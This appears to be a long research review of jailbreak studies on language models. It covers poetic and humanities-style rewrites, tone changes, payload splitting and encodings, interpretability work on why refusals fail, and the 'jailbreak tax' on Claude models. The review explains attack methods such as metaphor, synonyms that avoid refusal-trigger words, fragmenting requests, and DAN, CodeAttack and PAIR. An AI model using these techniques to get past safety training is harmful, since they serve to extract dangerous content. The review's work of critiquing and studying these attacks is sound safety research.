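| Llama 4 Maverick | 70% | 5.1% | 43.4% |
| Grok 4 | 35% | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50% | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 25 | 62% | 8.1% | 43.1% |

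The average model gave an unsafe response to about 97 of the 1,200 prose prompts (8.08%) and about 517 of the poems (43.07%). DeepSeek Chat V3.1 did so for about 106 prose prompts and 921 poems, and GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest model in the test, for about 10 and 18.

The title calls poetry a "universal" jailbreak, and Bisconti and colleagues write that every kind of model they tested became less safe. But five of the 25 models changed by about five percentage points or less on the converted prompts, and one of those, Claude Haiku 4.5, became slightly safer. The company behind a model predicted its score fairly well. DeepSeek's models averaged 72% on verse, Google's 66%, OpenAI's 9% and Anthropic's 5%. The OpenAI and Anthropic results show that a language model can read a poem and still refuse most harmful requests.

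Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that smaller models resist verse better than larger ones from the same family, but any general pattern is weak. The GPT-5 models fit it, with the converted prompts succeeding 1.5% of the time on nano, 3.7% on mini and 6.1% on the full model. But the rates for Google's three Gemini models were within two points of each other, and OpenAI's two open models reversed the order, with 23% for the smaller and 9% for the larger.

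The subject of the request affected success less than the model did. Success rates rose in all 12 categories, most for privacy (from 8% to 53%) and least for sexual content (from 12% to 37%). Results varied more among the handmade poems. Two of the poems about cyberattacks worked on 21 of the 25 models, while the one about psychological abuse worked on six. Each topic had only one poem, so the difference could come from the writing rather than the topic.

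### Eighteen times, five times or three times

In their abstract, Bisconti and colleagues write that converting the prompts to verse produced success rates "up to 18 times higher" than in prose. Only Qwen3 Max showed an increase that large, from 2.93% to 55.44%, a ratio of 18.9. The next largest ratio was 10.9, for gpt-oss-120b, and the ratio of the average verse rate to the average prose rate was 5.3.

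The increase in percentage points is a better measure of the effect of verse than a ratio like this, which depends heavily on the small number of unsafe responses to prose. Qwen3 Max gave unsafe responses to only about 35 of the prose prompts. If it had given 70, and the same number for poems, the ratio would have halved. DeepSeek Chat V3.1 gave about 815 more unsafe responses in verse than in prose, compared with about 630 more for Qwen3 Max, yet its ratio was only 8.7.

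In the introduction, the researchers give a different figure, writing that the poems succeeded "up to three times" as often as prose across all providers. Three is not the maximum in any of their results for verse. The ratio ranges from 2.5 for Anthropic to 9.8 for Qwen by provider, and from 3.1 for sexual content to 7.9 for specialised advice by category. The figure may be left over from an earlier draft, since the same introduction has the word "placeholder" where the names of two judges should be.

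Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, accepts the eighteenfold increase uncritically and calls it a jump "never observed in surface attacks". But the proportional increase was infinite for Wei and colleagues' encoding attack on Claude v1.3, because plain requests had a success rate of zero.

Bisconti and colleagues also compare verse with the jailbreaks that MLCommons had built into its benchmark. The MLCommons jailbreaks raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, while verse raised it from 8% to 43%. Because the first doubled the rate and the second multiplied it by five, the researchers conclude that verse moves models much further from safe behaviour. But the final rates are nearly the same, and most of the difference in the ratios comes from the starting rates. The researchers also say that the two sets of figures are not directly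 comparable, because different judges produced them.

### What changed besides the verse

A fair test of verse would make the same request once in prose and once in verse, and keep everything else the same. Bisconti and colleagues say they built matched pairs of prose and verse prompts, and in the abstract they present the handmade poems' 62% success rate as an improvement on "non-poetic baselines". But they report prose results only for the AILuminate prompts, so the paper doesn't show how often the 20 handmade requests would have succeeded in plain prose.

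This matters most for the models that resisted the converted poems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 45% of the handmade poems and under 10% of the converted ones, and the gap for gpt-oss-120b was even larger. People may write more effective poems than DeepSeek-R1 does, or some of the 20 requests may have been easier to get answered in any form. The researchers may also have kept the poems that worked best, since one table describes them as the "Top 20" curated prompts without explaining how they were chosen. If the researchers chose the poems by testing them on some of the same models, the 62% overstates how well a new poem would do.

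The converted prompts have prose versions for comparison, but the rewriting changed more than the line breaks. DeepSeek-R1 had to keep the original task while using imagery, metaphor or rhythm, and its examples all ended in a clear instruction. The researchers then checked that each poem still belonged to the same hazard category, and discarded fewer than 1%. This check was loose, because a poem about what happens to sugar in a hot oven is still about baking, but a model could answer it without giving a recipe. The rewriting could also make a request more explicit, for example by adding a final line demanding a recipe to a prompt that only hinted at wanting one.

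Metaphor is a bigger complication because, unlike rhyme alone, it can hide what the request is about. In the baker poem, the oven is "secret" and the cake's layers "intertwine", so a reader might wonder whether the subject is really cake. If a model answers a dangerous version of that poem, it may have failed to refuse because of the verse, the metaphor, or the story, which could make the request look like fiction.

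Bisconti and colleagues accept much of this. They call some drift in meaning "inherent to versification" and say they did not isolate figurative language, metre, unusual wording or narrative. They plan to use minimal pairs, prompts that differ in only one of these respects. They also acknowledge that all 1,200 conversions came from one model with one set of instructions, so poems written another way might give different numbers.

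The harmless imitation asks for the method "line by measured line", which might lead a model to reply in verse. The unsafe responses the researchers quote are in ordinary prose, so most of the effect probably comes from disguising the request. But disguising the answer as well may add to the effect, as it did with Wei and colleagues' encodings.

### What the judges counted as unsafe

The judging criteria for an unsafe response included steps, technical details, advice that makes harm easier, and "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request". A model could therefore count as jailbroken if it replied to the cake poem with a cheerful verse that gave no instructions.

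The researchers used the same rule for prose, which only partly solves the problem. When a user asks plainly for a recipe, the model mostly either refuses or gives one. When the request is a poem, the model can also discuss the poem. One of the researchers' examples of a safe response does this in general terms, so they didn't mean to count every such discussion as unsafe. But it is hard to distinguish discussing a request from engaging with it, and a judge has to do so far more often for verse than for prose.

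Their reply to this worry is not convincing. They note that language models acting as judges are known to exaggerate harm, often because the models react to keywords. Yet they call their own evaluation "deliberately conservative" and conclude that the true success rates are probably higher than reported. If their judges also exaggerated harm, the true rates would be lower. They support their claim of caution by noting that their prose success rates were below those from MLCommons, but that could also be because the two evaluations covered different models.

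The human labels could have shown whether the judges graded verse as reliably as prose, but Bisconti and colleagues report only "strong agreement" between people and judges, without a figure or a comparison of verse with prose. In the introduction they describe the human sample as 5% of all responses, but 600 out of 60,000 is 1%. The three judges were among the 25 models tested. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote the poems, so in some cases it wrote the prompt, answered it and helped grade the answer.

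The increase from 106 unsafe responses to 921 is probably too large to result from the judges alone. But Nguyen and colleagues' translation attack showed how much a count can depend on the judge. Until someone rescores the poems with a judge that requires a usable answer, the 43% is best read as the share of poems that models complied with in some harmful way.

Outsiders can't easily rescore the handmade poems. *Versificação Adversarial em Português como Operador de Jailbreak em LLMs* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the researchers told WIRED the poems were too dangerous to share and that writing them was "probably easier than one might think". Their caution is reasonable, but it means other researchers have to take the 62% on trust. The converted set would be easier to imitate, since others could write their own poems from a standard benchmark and test them with different judges.

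### Is it verse, or any unusual style?

Piercosma Bisconti said that "poetry is just one example" in a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in May 2026. He added that a user could rewrite a prompt in nearly any style. If he is right, the weakness has little to do with poetry itself, and other styles should work too.

Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, published in the same month as the poetry paper, tested eleven tones of voice on 16 models, most of them small and open. The tones included frightened, curious, compassionate, flattering and threatening, but none was verse. The researchers took 512 harmful requests from three existing collections, put each one inside fixed sentences that expressed a tone, and also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite it more naturally.

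The fixed sentences left the wording of the harmful request unchanged. A frightened user would still ask how to bake a chocolate cake, but with anxious words around the question. So half of this study tests the effect of adding emotional language, which is closer to persuasion than to disguise. The natural rewrites are a better comparison with verse, although they also state the subject of the request openly.

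Panda and Rai report that changing the tone raised the success rate by as much as 57 percentage points. The largest increase was for Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, whose rate on HarmBench requests rose from 7% to 64.5% with the natural rewrites. On the same requests, the rate rose from 9% to 28% for GPT-4o mini and from 1.5% to 7% for the largest Qwen2.5 model.

These increases seem to compare one attempt with eleven. Averaged over the 16 models, the natural rewrites succeeded on 36% of the HarmBench requests, but the most successful single tone averaged only 14% in Panda and Rai's results. Both numbers can be right only if the 36% counts a request as successful whenever at least one of the eleven tones worked. The researchers tried the plain request only once. Eleven neutral rewordings of it would have been a better control than sending it eleven times, because they set the models to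 give nearly the same answer each time.

Each tone did much less on its own. The plain HarmBench requests succeeded 10% of the time on average. Curiosity, fear and compassion reached between 12% and 14%, while passive aggression, scolding and threats stayed below 3%, so hostile wording seems to have made models refuse more. Oddly, every tone averaged far below the plain requests on the JailbreakHub collection. Tone alone may rarely help, or Panda and Rai may have calculated their two sets of averages differently.

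They checked their judge, GPT-4.1, against two people on 400 responses, and it missed harmful content in 6% of them. But all 400 responses answered requests in their original wording, so the check doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 judges answers to emotional requests.

Adding feeling to a request, as in this study, seems to help an attacker a little per attempt, whereas converting requests to verse raised the average success rate by 35 percentage points on the first attempt. The two effects aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different models, requests and judges. Still, the gap suggests that verse does more than change the tone, perhaps because a poem replaces the words of the request, while an anxious sentence mostly adds to them.

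### The report of 31 systems

The New York Times article that quoted Bisconti reported that researchers in Italy had used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems. The article did not name a paper, but the poetry study covered only 25 models. The more likely source is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same lab that Bisconti co-wrote. It tested 31 models from spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

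In that paper, the researchers again started from AILuminate prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote them in five styles borrowed from the humanities, none of them poetry, including a science fiction tale, a theological debate and a rambling memoir. Each rewrite also includes a scholarly task for the model, such as translating or interpreting the text, and completing the task produces the forbidden answer. With the cake recipe, the model might have to explain the cook's instructions hidden in an old text about a feast.

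Plain prompts succeeded 3.8% of the time. Prompts rewritten in the five styles succeeded 55% of the time on average, ranging from 37% for the memoir to 65% for the theological debate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe responses to 9% of the rewritten prompts, GPT-5.4 to 30% and Gemini 3 Flash to 81%. The researchers "tricked" 31 systems in the sense that every model failed at least some of the time, but failure rates varied as widely as they had with verse.

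Galisai and colleagues see their results as evidence of a general weakness in handling unfamiliar styles. That is hard to establish because they deliberately combined an unusual style with a competing objective, so a model may have complied because of the scholarly task rather than the strange wording. Both studies tested at least five of the same models, which allows a rough comparison. The success rate rose from 9% with converted poems to 56% with the new rewrites for gpt-oss-120b, from 23% to 60% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 0.6% to 25.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It rose less for Meta's two Llama 4 models, from 43% to 64% and from 50% to 62%. The scholarly tasks may account for much of the difference, especially in the OpenAI and Anthropic models, though the studies also used different judges.

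The new judges also had stricter instructions, which were to call a response unsafe whenever they were uncertain. They saw only the response, not the request, and the definition of a safe response required an explicit or implied refusal. A harmless essay on the old text about the feast would not strictly meet that definition, because it doesn't refuse anything. With the same instructions, the judges rated only 3.8% of responses to plain prompts unsafe, so they can't have been calling everything unsafe. But the rewritten prompts ask for long interpretations, and a judge is more likely to be uncertain about those.

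One of the five styles comes close to combining restyling with splitting a request into chunks. Its prompts scatter the harmful meaning in fragments through a text for the model to reconstruct, which is payload splitting in a literary setting. Its success rate was between 37%, the rate for the weakest style, and 65%, the rate for the strongest. Galisai and colleagues didn't test the same fragments in plain prose or the same literary style without fragments, so the result doesn't show whether the two tactics strengthen each other.

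In the New York Times article, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Claude has several layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". Neither study contradicts this. In both, researchers sent prompts to models through standard developer interfaces, and Bisconti and colleagues say they did not assess the extra filters a company may place around a model.

### From poems to songs

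None of these studies tested lyrics. Queiroz comes closest by listing forms to test, in a paper that critiques the poetry study and proposes further research but reports no experiment. He notes that about 260 million people speak Portuguese and that its traditions include several sung or improvised forms, among them rap and *repente*, in which singers make up verses on the spot. He asks whether such verse could be more effective, since models may have seen fewer safety examples in Portuguese than in English.

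His main objection is that Bisconti and colleagues treat "poetry" as one thing. They didn't vary metre, rhyme or the way sentences run over line endings, so they can't tell which features matter. He proposes writing the same request in lines of different lengths, from seven syllables to twelve, and changing the stresses. The syllables need careful counting, because readers can often scan the same Portuguese line as nine or ten, depending on which vowels run together. He also suggests testing experimental prose in the manner of Gertrude Stein or James Joyce, which is as far from ordinary instructions as a poem is but has no verse form. If such prose worked equally well, verse form would hardly matter.

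Queiroz is less fair when he complains that the study gives no results by model or by type of risk, because the revised paper has tables of both. He is right that it has no breakdown by poetic style. Its tables also don't separate English from Italian, so the study gives little evidence of how the effect varies between languages.

His objection is even stronger for songs. Lyrics typed into a chatbot lose their tune. They share line breaks and often rhyme with poems, but usually have plainer words, more repetition and a chorus. Whether the poetry results also hold for lyrics depends on which features caused them. If rhyme and short lines make a model less likely to refuse, lyrics should work about as well as poems. If metaphor matters most, a typical pop song would be a weaker disguise, because its meaning is easier to follow.

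A refrain could make the attack more or less likely to succeed. If the chorus contains the request, the model and any filter process the sensitive words several times. If the chorus is about something else, it adds harmless text around the request. The closest evidence on the effect of harmless text comes from Wei and colleagues' "poems" condition, which surrounded a plain question with requests for innocent poems. On GPT-4, it succeeded on only three more requests out of 32 than the plain question alone.

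Song genres carry expectations that odes and sonnets may not. Murder ballads and many rap songs describe violence in detail, and a model's pretraining data will include thousands of them as ordinary entertainment, so the model might treat a violent request in that form as fiction. On the other hand, people often ask chatbots to write songs, so developers may have trained models more to refuse dangerous lyrics than dangerous sonnets. The poetry study's results don't show which is the case. The study also wasn't designed to test requests for answers in lyrics or for songs that are themselves harmful.

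A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could write each request in plain prose, metaphorical prose, literal rhyme and metaphorical rhyme, then add a chorus to both rhyming versions. They would send every version equally often and have judges check whether each response contained a usable answer. For the cake recipe, the literal rhyme would name the flour and the oven, while the metaphorical one might mention snow and a captive sun. If the metaphorical prose got usable answers as often as the song, that would suggest the rhyme and chorus had little effect.

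## Why form and fragmentation lower refusal

Changing a poem's rhyme or metaphors can show which features help it get past a model, but not what goes wrong inside the model. Federico Pierucci, who co-wrote the poetry study, told the German broadcaster DW that his team could not yet say whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor contributed most. The team has since examined a model's internal activity for an answer, and other groups have done the same for other kinds of jailbreak.

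### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose a model refuses a plain request for the cake recipe but answers when the user sings it. One explanation is unrecognised harm, in which the model interprets the song well enough to answer it, but nothing in its processing marks the request as forbidden. Another is a missed trigger, in which the processing marks the request as forbidden but this doesn't lead to a refusal. The last is a competing task, in which the model detects the harm and may even start to refuse, but the task has a stronger effect on its output. With a song, the task might be to interpret the lyrics or reply in song, and with a split request it is to join the pieces.

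Here, a model "recognises" harm if its internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, whether or not it has anything like an opinion about them.

| Explanation | Internal activity once the model has read the request | What should bring refusals back |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised harm | Resembles that for a harmless request | Naming the forbidden subject openly |
| Missed trigger | Resembles that for a harmful request, without the usual signs of refusal | Training that ties refusal more closely to recognised harm |
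| Competing task | Resembles that for a harmful request, perhaps with signs of refusal too | Removing the extra task but keeping the disguise |

The two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023 only roughly match these explanations. Mismatched generalization could produce either unrecognised harm or a missed trigger, while competing objectives correspond to the competing task. More than one explanation can be true, because two models may answer the same song for different reasons.

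### Reading a model's activations

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. It then revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers can record activations only if they can run the model themselves, so the studies below all use open models.

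No single number means "harmful", so researchers often compare averages. They record the activations for a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result, v, is a direction. If each request had only two activations, and these averaged (5, 2) for questions about cake and (1, 2) for questions about bread, v would be (4, 0), so only the first number would separate the two subjects. A new question with activations of (4, 9) would fall on the cake side because 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. Researchers can use the same method to measure how far a disguised request lies in the harmful direction.

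A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt is about cake. If it works on new prompts, the activations contain information that correlates with being about cake. But the probe may be detecting something else, such as length, if the cake prompts were longer. Even if the information is about cake, the model's refusals may not depend on it. If the probe fails, the information may still exist in a form the probe can't detect or in a part of the model that nobody recorded.

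Steering gives better evidence about causes. Researchers add a direction to the model's activations as it runs and check whether its behaviour changes. This can show that the direction affects refusal, but a particular jailbreak may still work in some other way.

### Harm and refusal are separate signals

A missed trigger is possible only if a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three small open models can do this. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations after the formatting markers that end the user's turn. Removing these markers lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 85% on Llama 2, from 98% to 81% on Qwen2 and from 96% to 59% on Llama 3.

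The researchers then looked at the models' mistakes. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were mostly like those for other harmful requests, but its activations after the markers were more like those for harmless ones. The pattern was reversed when a model refused a harmless request. Activations at the end of the request therefore seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, while those after the markers seem to reflect the decision to refuse.

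A steering experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the view that the harmfulness and refusal directions carry different information. They took harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction left it at no.

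Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks based on computer-generated strings of characters, persuasion and templates. Some of these weakened the refusal signal without fully removing the harmfulness signal, which is consistent with the model detecting harm but failing to trigger a refusal.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three other jailbreaks, which affected the signals differently. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place, again like a missed trigger. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as computer code, suppressed both signals, so they closely resembled those for a harmless prompt. PAIR, the repeated rewriting that Glukhov and colleagues compared with decomposition, suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal.

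In Chua and colleagues' PAIR data, the model answered even though the refusal direction was not suppressed. This contradicts one of their main findings, that successful attacks suppress that direction. Something else may have outweighed the refusal signal, as the competing-task explanation would predict. Or the direction they measured may not reliably indicate refusal for reworded requests.

Chua and colleagues also recorded activations while the models wrote the first 32 tokens of their answers. The harmfulness signal returned, strongly for DAN and PAIR and moderately for CodeAttack, but by then the models had begun to comply, and they continued. The researchers conclude that the models know what they are writing. That may be true, but a signal during the answer doesn't show that the models had recognised the question as harmful, because an answer usually names the harmful subject even if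 the question didn't. The researchers also measured each attack at the token where its signals peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible.

Of the three attacks, PAIR is the most similar to restyling because it changes the wording but keeps the request. CodeAttack is the most similar to splitting because the model has to recover the request from an unusual format. Both left the harmfulness signal low at the end of the prompt, which suggests that the model didn't detect the harm. But this is useful evidence about song lyrics and split requests only if jailbreaks that look similar also lower refusal in the same way.

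### Do all jailbreaks work the same way?

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) tested 10,800 jailbreak attempts, covering 35 methods and 300 harmful requests, on five small open models. The researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of each prompt to predict whether the attempt would succeed. The data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the models and at least 70% of the time on the other two. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about the outcome before the model had written anything.

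The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and on some methods the probes did worse than guessing. If every jailbreak worked by removing the same harmfulness signal, the probes should have done better on the method left out. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt, though they accept that a common signal might exist in a form their probes can't detect.

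They also steered the models with the probes, and could nearly double the rate at which the models answered harmful requests. This shows that the features affect behaviour. But the researchers tested steering on 100 plain requests, so the result doesn't show which features a given jailbreak changes.

Different jailbreaks can exploit something that many models have in common. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models with 10,329 jailbreak prompts and sampled ten answers to each. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, listed the 100 others whose activations were closest to each prompt's in each model, and checked how much the two models' lists overlapped. For example, two models represent a question about cake differently if one places it close to questions about bread and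 the other places it close to questions about birthdays.

The strength of a jailbreak on one model was always a good guide to whether it would work on a very similar model, but only sometimes for less similar models. The link was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

Angell and colleagues then made some models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the imitator on some of its own refusals so that it kept its safety training. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 means complete agreement about neighbours. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the imitator had never trained on that model's answers to harmful requests.

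They take this as a sign that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and "not merely" because safety training fails to generalise. The experiment doesn't rule out that simpler explanation. If two models represent songs in similar ways, and both developers left songs out of their safety training, the same songs will get past both. The poetry results also differ widely between developers, which is evidence against a flaw that training can't fix. The study helps explain why a poem that works on one model often works on others. But it doesn't show whether the cause is unrecognised harm, a missed trigger or a competing task, because similar models could share any of the three.

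### Separating the request from its framing

The competing-task explanation assumes that presenting the same request differently can change the model's decision. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) call the presentation the framing and the request the goal. They built a set of 6,269 prompts, mostly with the help of GPT-4.1, in which the same goal appears in several framings and the same framing appears with several goals. For example, the cake question might come up in a film script or in a request for advice about a friend.

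They then trained a small network to turn a model's activations into two summaries, one for the goal and one for the framing, but the network only partly separated the two. On Llama 3 8B, differences in goal accounted for 37% of the variation in the goal summary, and differences in framing for 18%. In the framing summary, framing accounted for 22% and goal for 18%, so it reflected the goal almost as much as the framing. The framing summary separated them better on Qwen3 4B, where framing accounted for 29% and goal for 20%.

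The goal and framing signals were also strongest at different layers. Farzam and colleagues infer that models process them through "distinct pathways", but they trained the network to separate the two signals. Its success shows only that the activations contain enough information to separate them to some extent, which the model itself may never do.

The paper also proposes a simple model of the decision. Each consideration i, such as usefulness or safety, has a benefit rᵢ and a penalty bᵢ, and the framing F determines how much weight ωᵢ it gets. The model complies if

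Σ ωᵢ(F) × (rᵢ − bᵢ) > U,

where U is a threshold it has learned. Suppose that answering the cake question scores +1 for usefulness and −1 for safety, and that the threshold is 0. If a plain question puts a weight of 0.3 on usefulness and 0.7 on safety, the total is −0.4 and the model refuses. If a song reverses the weights, the total is +0.4 and the model answers. The recipe is just as forbidden in both cases, but safety counts for less when the user sings.

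This is a precise version of the competing-task explanation. Farzam and colleagues used the formula to motivate a jailbreak detector, but they didn't measure the weights or test it, so the formula remains a hypothesis about how framing might work.

### What a model does with verse

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), the poetry researchers' follow-up study, tested Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, with 1,197 harmful prose prompts and 1,200 poems based on the same benchmark. The model gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prose prompts and 47% of the poems.

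They studied attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it writes the next one. For the first 50 tokens of every answer, they measured how much attention went to six kinds of token in the prompt, including figurative language, harmful content and punctuation. They did this separately for three stages of the answer and four groups of layers, which gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers for each prompt.

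A probe using these numbers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Probes for predicting whether the model would give an unsafe answer were much less accurate, at 67% for prose and 66% for verse. Always guessing "safe" would have been right for about 53% of the poems.

In October 2026, the marketing consultant Kristaps Taranda discussed the follow-up in *Ar dzejoli var apiet MI drošības noteikumus. Ko tas mums īsti pasaka?*, a column in the Latvian magazine *Ir*. Taranda (2026) wrote that, at least in this case, the problem wasn't the model's failure to understand what it was reading. The probe result doesn't support this, because recognizing a poem doesn't require understanding it. A person who speaks no Portuguese can usually tell a Portuguese sonnet from a newspaper article by its shape. The 563 unsafe answers to poems are better evidence, since the model must have understood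 those poems well enough to produce answers the judges found harmful.

The high accuracy rules out the simple idea that verse works because Qwen3 14B handles it just like prose. But the probe may have been partly measuring something trivial, the length of the prompt. Punctuation was the most useful of the six kinds of token, and the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so a longer prompt leaves less for each one. The researchers averaged attention over the tokens of each kind, which doesn't remove this effect.

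The model may still fail to recognise the harm in a disguised request. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model's processing of style is out of step with its detection of harmful content, but they didn't measure whether it detected that content. The weak results of their safety probes don't show that it failed to, either. The 72 numbers are averages that discard a lot of detail, and the researchers suspect that safety decisions mostly happen in parts of the model other than attention. They also tested only one model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

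The more useful evidence comes from an experiment on 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts, which removed poetic devices from poems that had worked and added them to prose that the model had refused. Changing one device altered the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme moved 5 of 30 successful poems towards refusal, and adding rhyme moved 7 of 30 refused prose prompts towards unsafe answers. Almost any rewording might change a few outcomes out of 30, so these numbers don't show that rhyme itself has much effect.

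The researchers attributed those seven cases to word choice, not rhyme. To make the lines rhyme, they had replaced words that models typically refuse with synonyms. They then tested vocabulary separately. Putting the harmful words back into the poems and taking them out of the prose changed the outcomes consistently, while using moderately neutral words did not. They conclude that a literary jailbreak needs both an unusual style and softer words in place of the harmful ones.

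The original study gave no prose results for its 20 handmade poems. In the follow-up, Sorokoletova and colleagues tested 20 poems on the same four subjects, probably the same poems, along with prose versions. People labelled 7 responses to the poems and 6 responses to the prose as unsafe. Twenty pairs on a single model are too few to be conclusive, but here the handmade verse was only slightly more effective than prose, and the model answered many of the requests in either form.

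Of the three explanations, unrecognised harm fits restyling best, though not by much. The vocabulary test suggests that refusal depends heavily on particular words, and PAIR, which also rewords requests, lowered the harmfulness signal. But a missed trigger would explain the vocabulary test equally well if the missing words normally set off refusal. Measuring Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal at the end of a poem would help decide between the two. The signal should be low if the model doesn't recognise the harm, and high if the model recognises it but refusal isn't triggered.

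A competing task is a weaker explanation for why requests simply written in verse lower refusal. The unsafe answers quoted in the poetry study were in prose, which suggests the models weren't also trying to write verse. A competing task probably matters more when the prompt adds separate work, such as the scholarly tasks in the later humanities benchmark.

### What a model does with chunks

In *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful requests and found that fragmentation made open models less likely to begin an answer with a refusal rather than agreement. All three explanations predict this result, so it doesn't favour any of them.

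The controls that Yang and colleagues ran on *Jigsaw Puzzles* are more informative, although the researchers didn't look inside the models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied less often once they had written out the rejoined question. Unrecognised harm easily explains this drop, since the harm may be harder to see while the question is in pieces. Giarrusso and colleagues favour overload, a version of the competing-task explanation, for split requests. Overload could also explain the drop, because a model that has finished rejoining the question may have more capacity left to notice that it is harmful.

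Llama 3.1 70B's behavior is harder to explain. It usually refused questions that the user supplied whole inside the attack's wrapper, but it answered most of the same questions when they were split, even after writing them out in full. Llama may have already started to comply by the time it had put the question together, and detected the harm too late to stop. This would match what Chua and colleagues found for other attacks.

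The best explanation for payload splitting therefore depends on the model. Unrecognised harm fits GPT-4o and Gemini best, and late recognition may account for Llama. Competition accounts for most of the effect on GPT-4 Turbo, where nearly all of the effect came from the wrapper.

When a request is split into questions that are each innocent, these three explanations are not needed, because the model has no harm to recognise in any single question. The explanations still apply to any question that is harmful in itself.

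## Lyrics, chunks and encodings on the models of 2026

A disguised request is only useful to an attacker if the model understands it well enough to give a good answer. Earlier models often failed at this. GPT-3.5 Turbo could rarely read encoded requests, and some of the models that Yang and colleagues tested lost track of a question when it arrived in too many pieces. Tests on Anthropic's Claude models suggest that stronger models have much less trouble understanding disguised requests than weaker ones do.

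### The jailbreak tax

It is hard to measure how much a jailbreak reduces the quality of a harmful answer. Only an expert can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and even an expert needs to know what the same model would have written without the jailbreak. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. The researchers trained models to refuse questions about subjects such as maths, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

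Nikolić and colleagues report that all eight jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals on maths, but that accuracy fell by as much as 92%. They call this loss the jailbreak tax.

In May 2026, Anthropic published a study of the tax on newer models, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026). They calculate it as

tax = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

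Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 baking questions correctly when a user asks plainly, and 60 when the user asks in code. Accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, but the tax is 1 − 60/80, or 25%.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 64.6% right without a jailbreak and an average of 39.1% with one. Its tax was therefore 1 − 39.1/64.6, or 39.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, fell only from 92.4% to 87.3% when it could reason at length before answering, a tax of 5.5%.

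The formula doesn't correct for lucky guesses, which get about 25% of GPQA's four-option questions right. Haiku's lead over guessing shrank from 39.6 points to 14.1, a loss of 64%, while Opus's shrank from 67.4 to 62.3, a loss of 8%. The difference between the weak model's loss and the strong one's is therefore even larger than the published tax suggests.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude

Zhu and colleagues collected 28 jailbreaks from published papers, expert testers and submissions to Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role play or fake instructions. The researchers applied the jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Some questions mainly tested recall, while others required several steps of reasoning, such as planning how to copy a piece of DNA.

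For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer, including asking the model to decode the question first, and counted only the most successful one. They did the same for the plain questions, so the comparison is fair.

This table gives the average tax over all 28 jailbreaks, calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report. WMDP is the benchmark that Glukhov and colleagues used to test decomposition, and CloningScenarios contains the DNA problems.

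| Model | WMDP biology (mostly recall) | GPQA Diamond (mostly reasoning) | CloningScenarios (long reasoning problems) | Average of all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33.0% | 39.5% | 31.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 13.7% | 26.8% | 29.7% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 23.7% | 27.4% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.9% | 17.8% | 17.3% | 11.8% |
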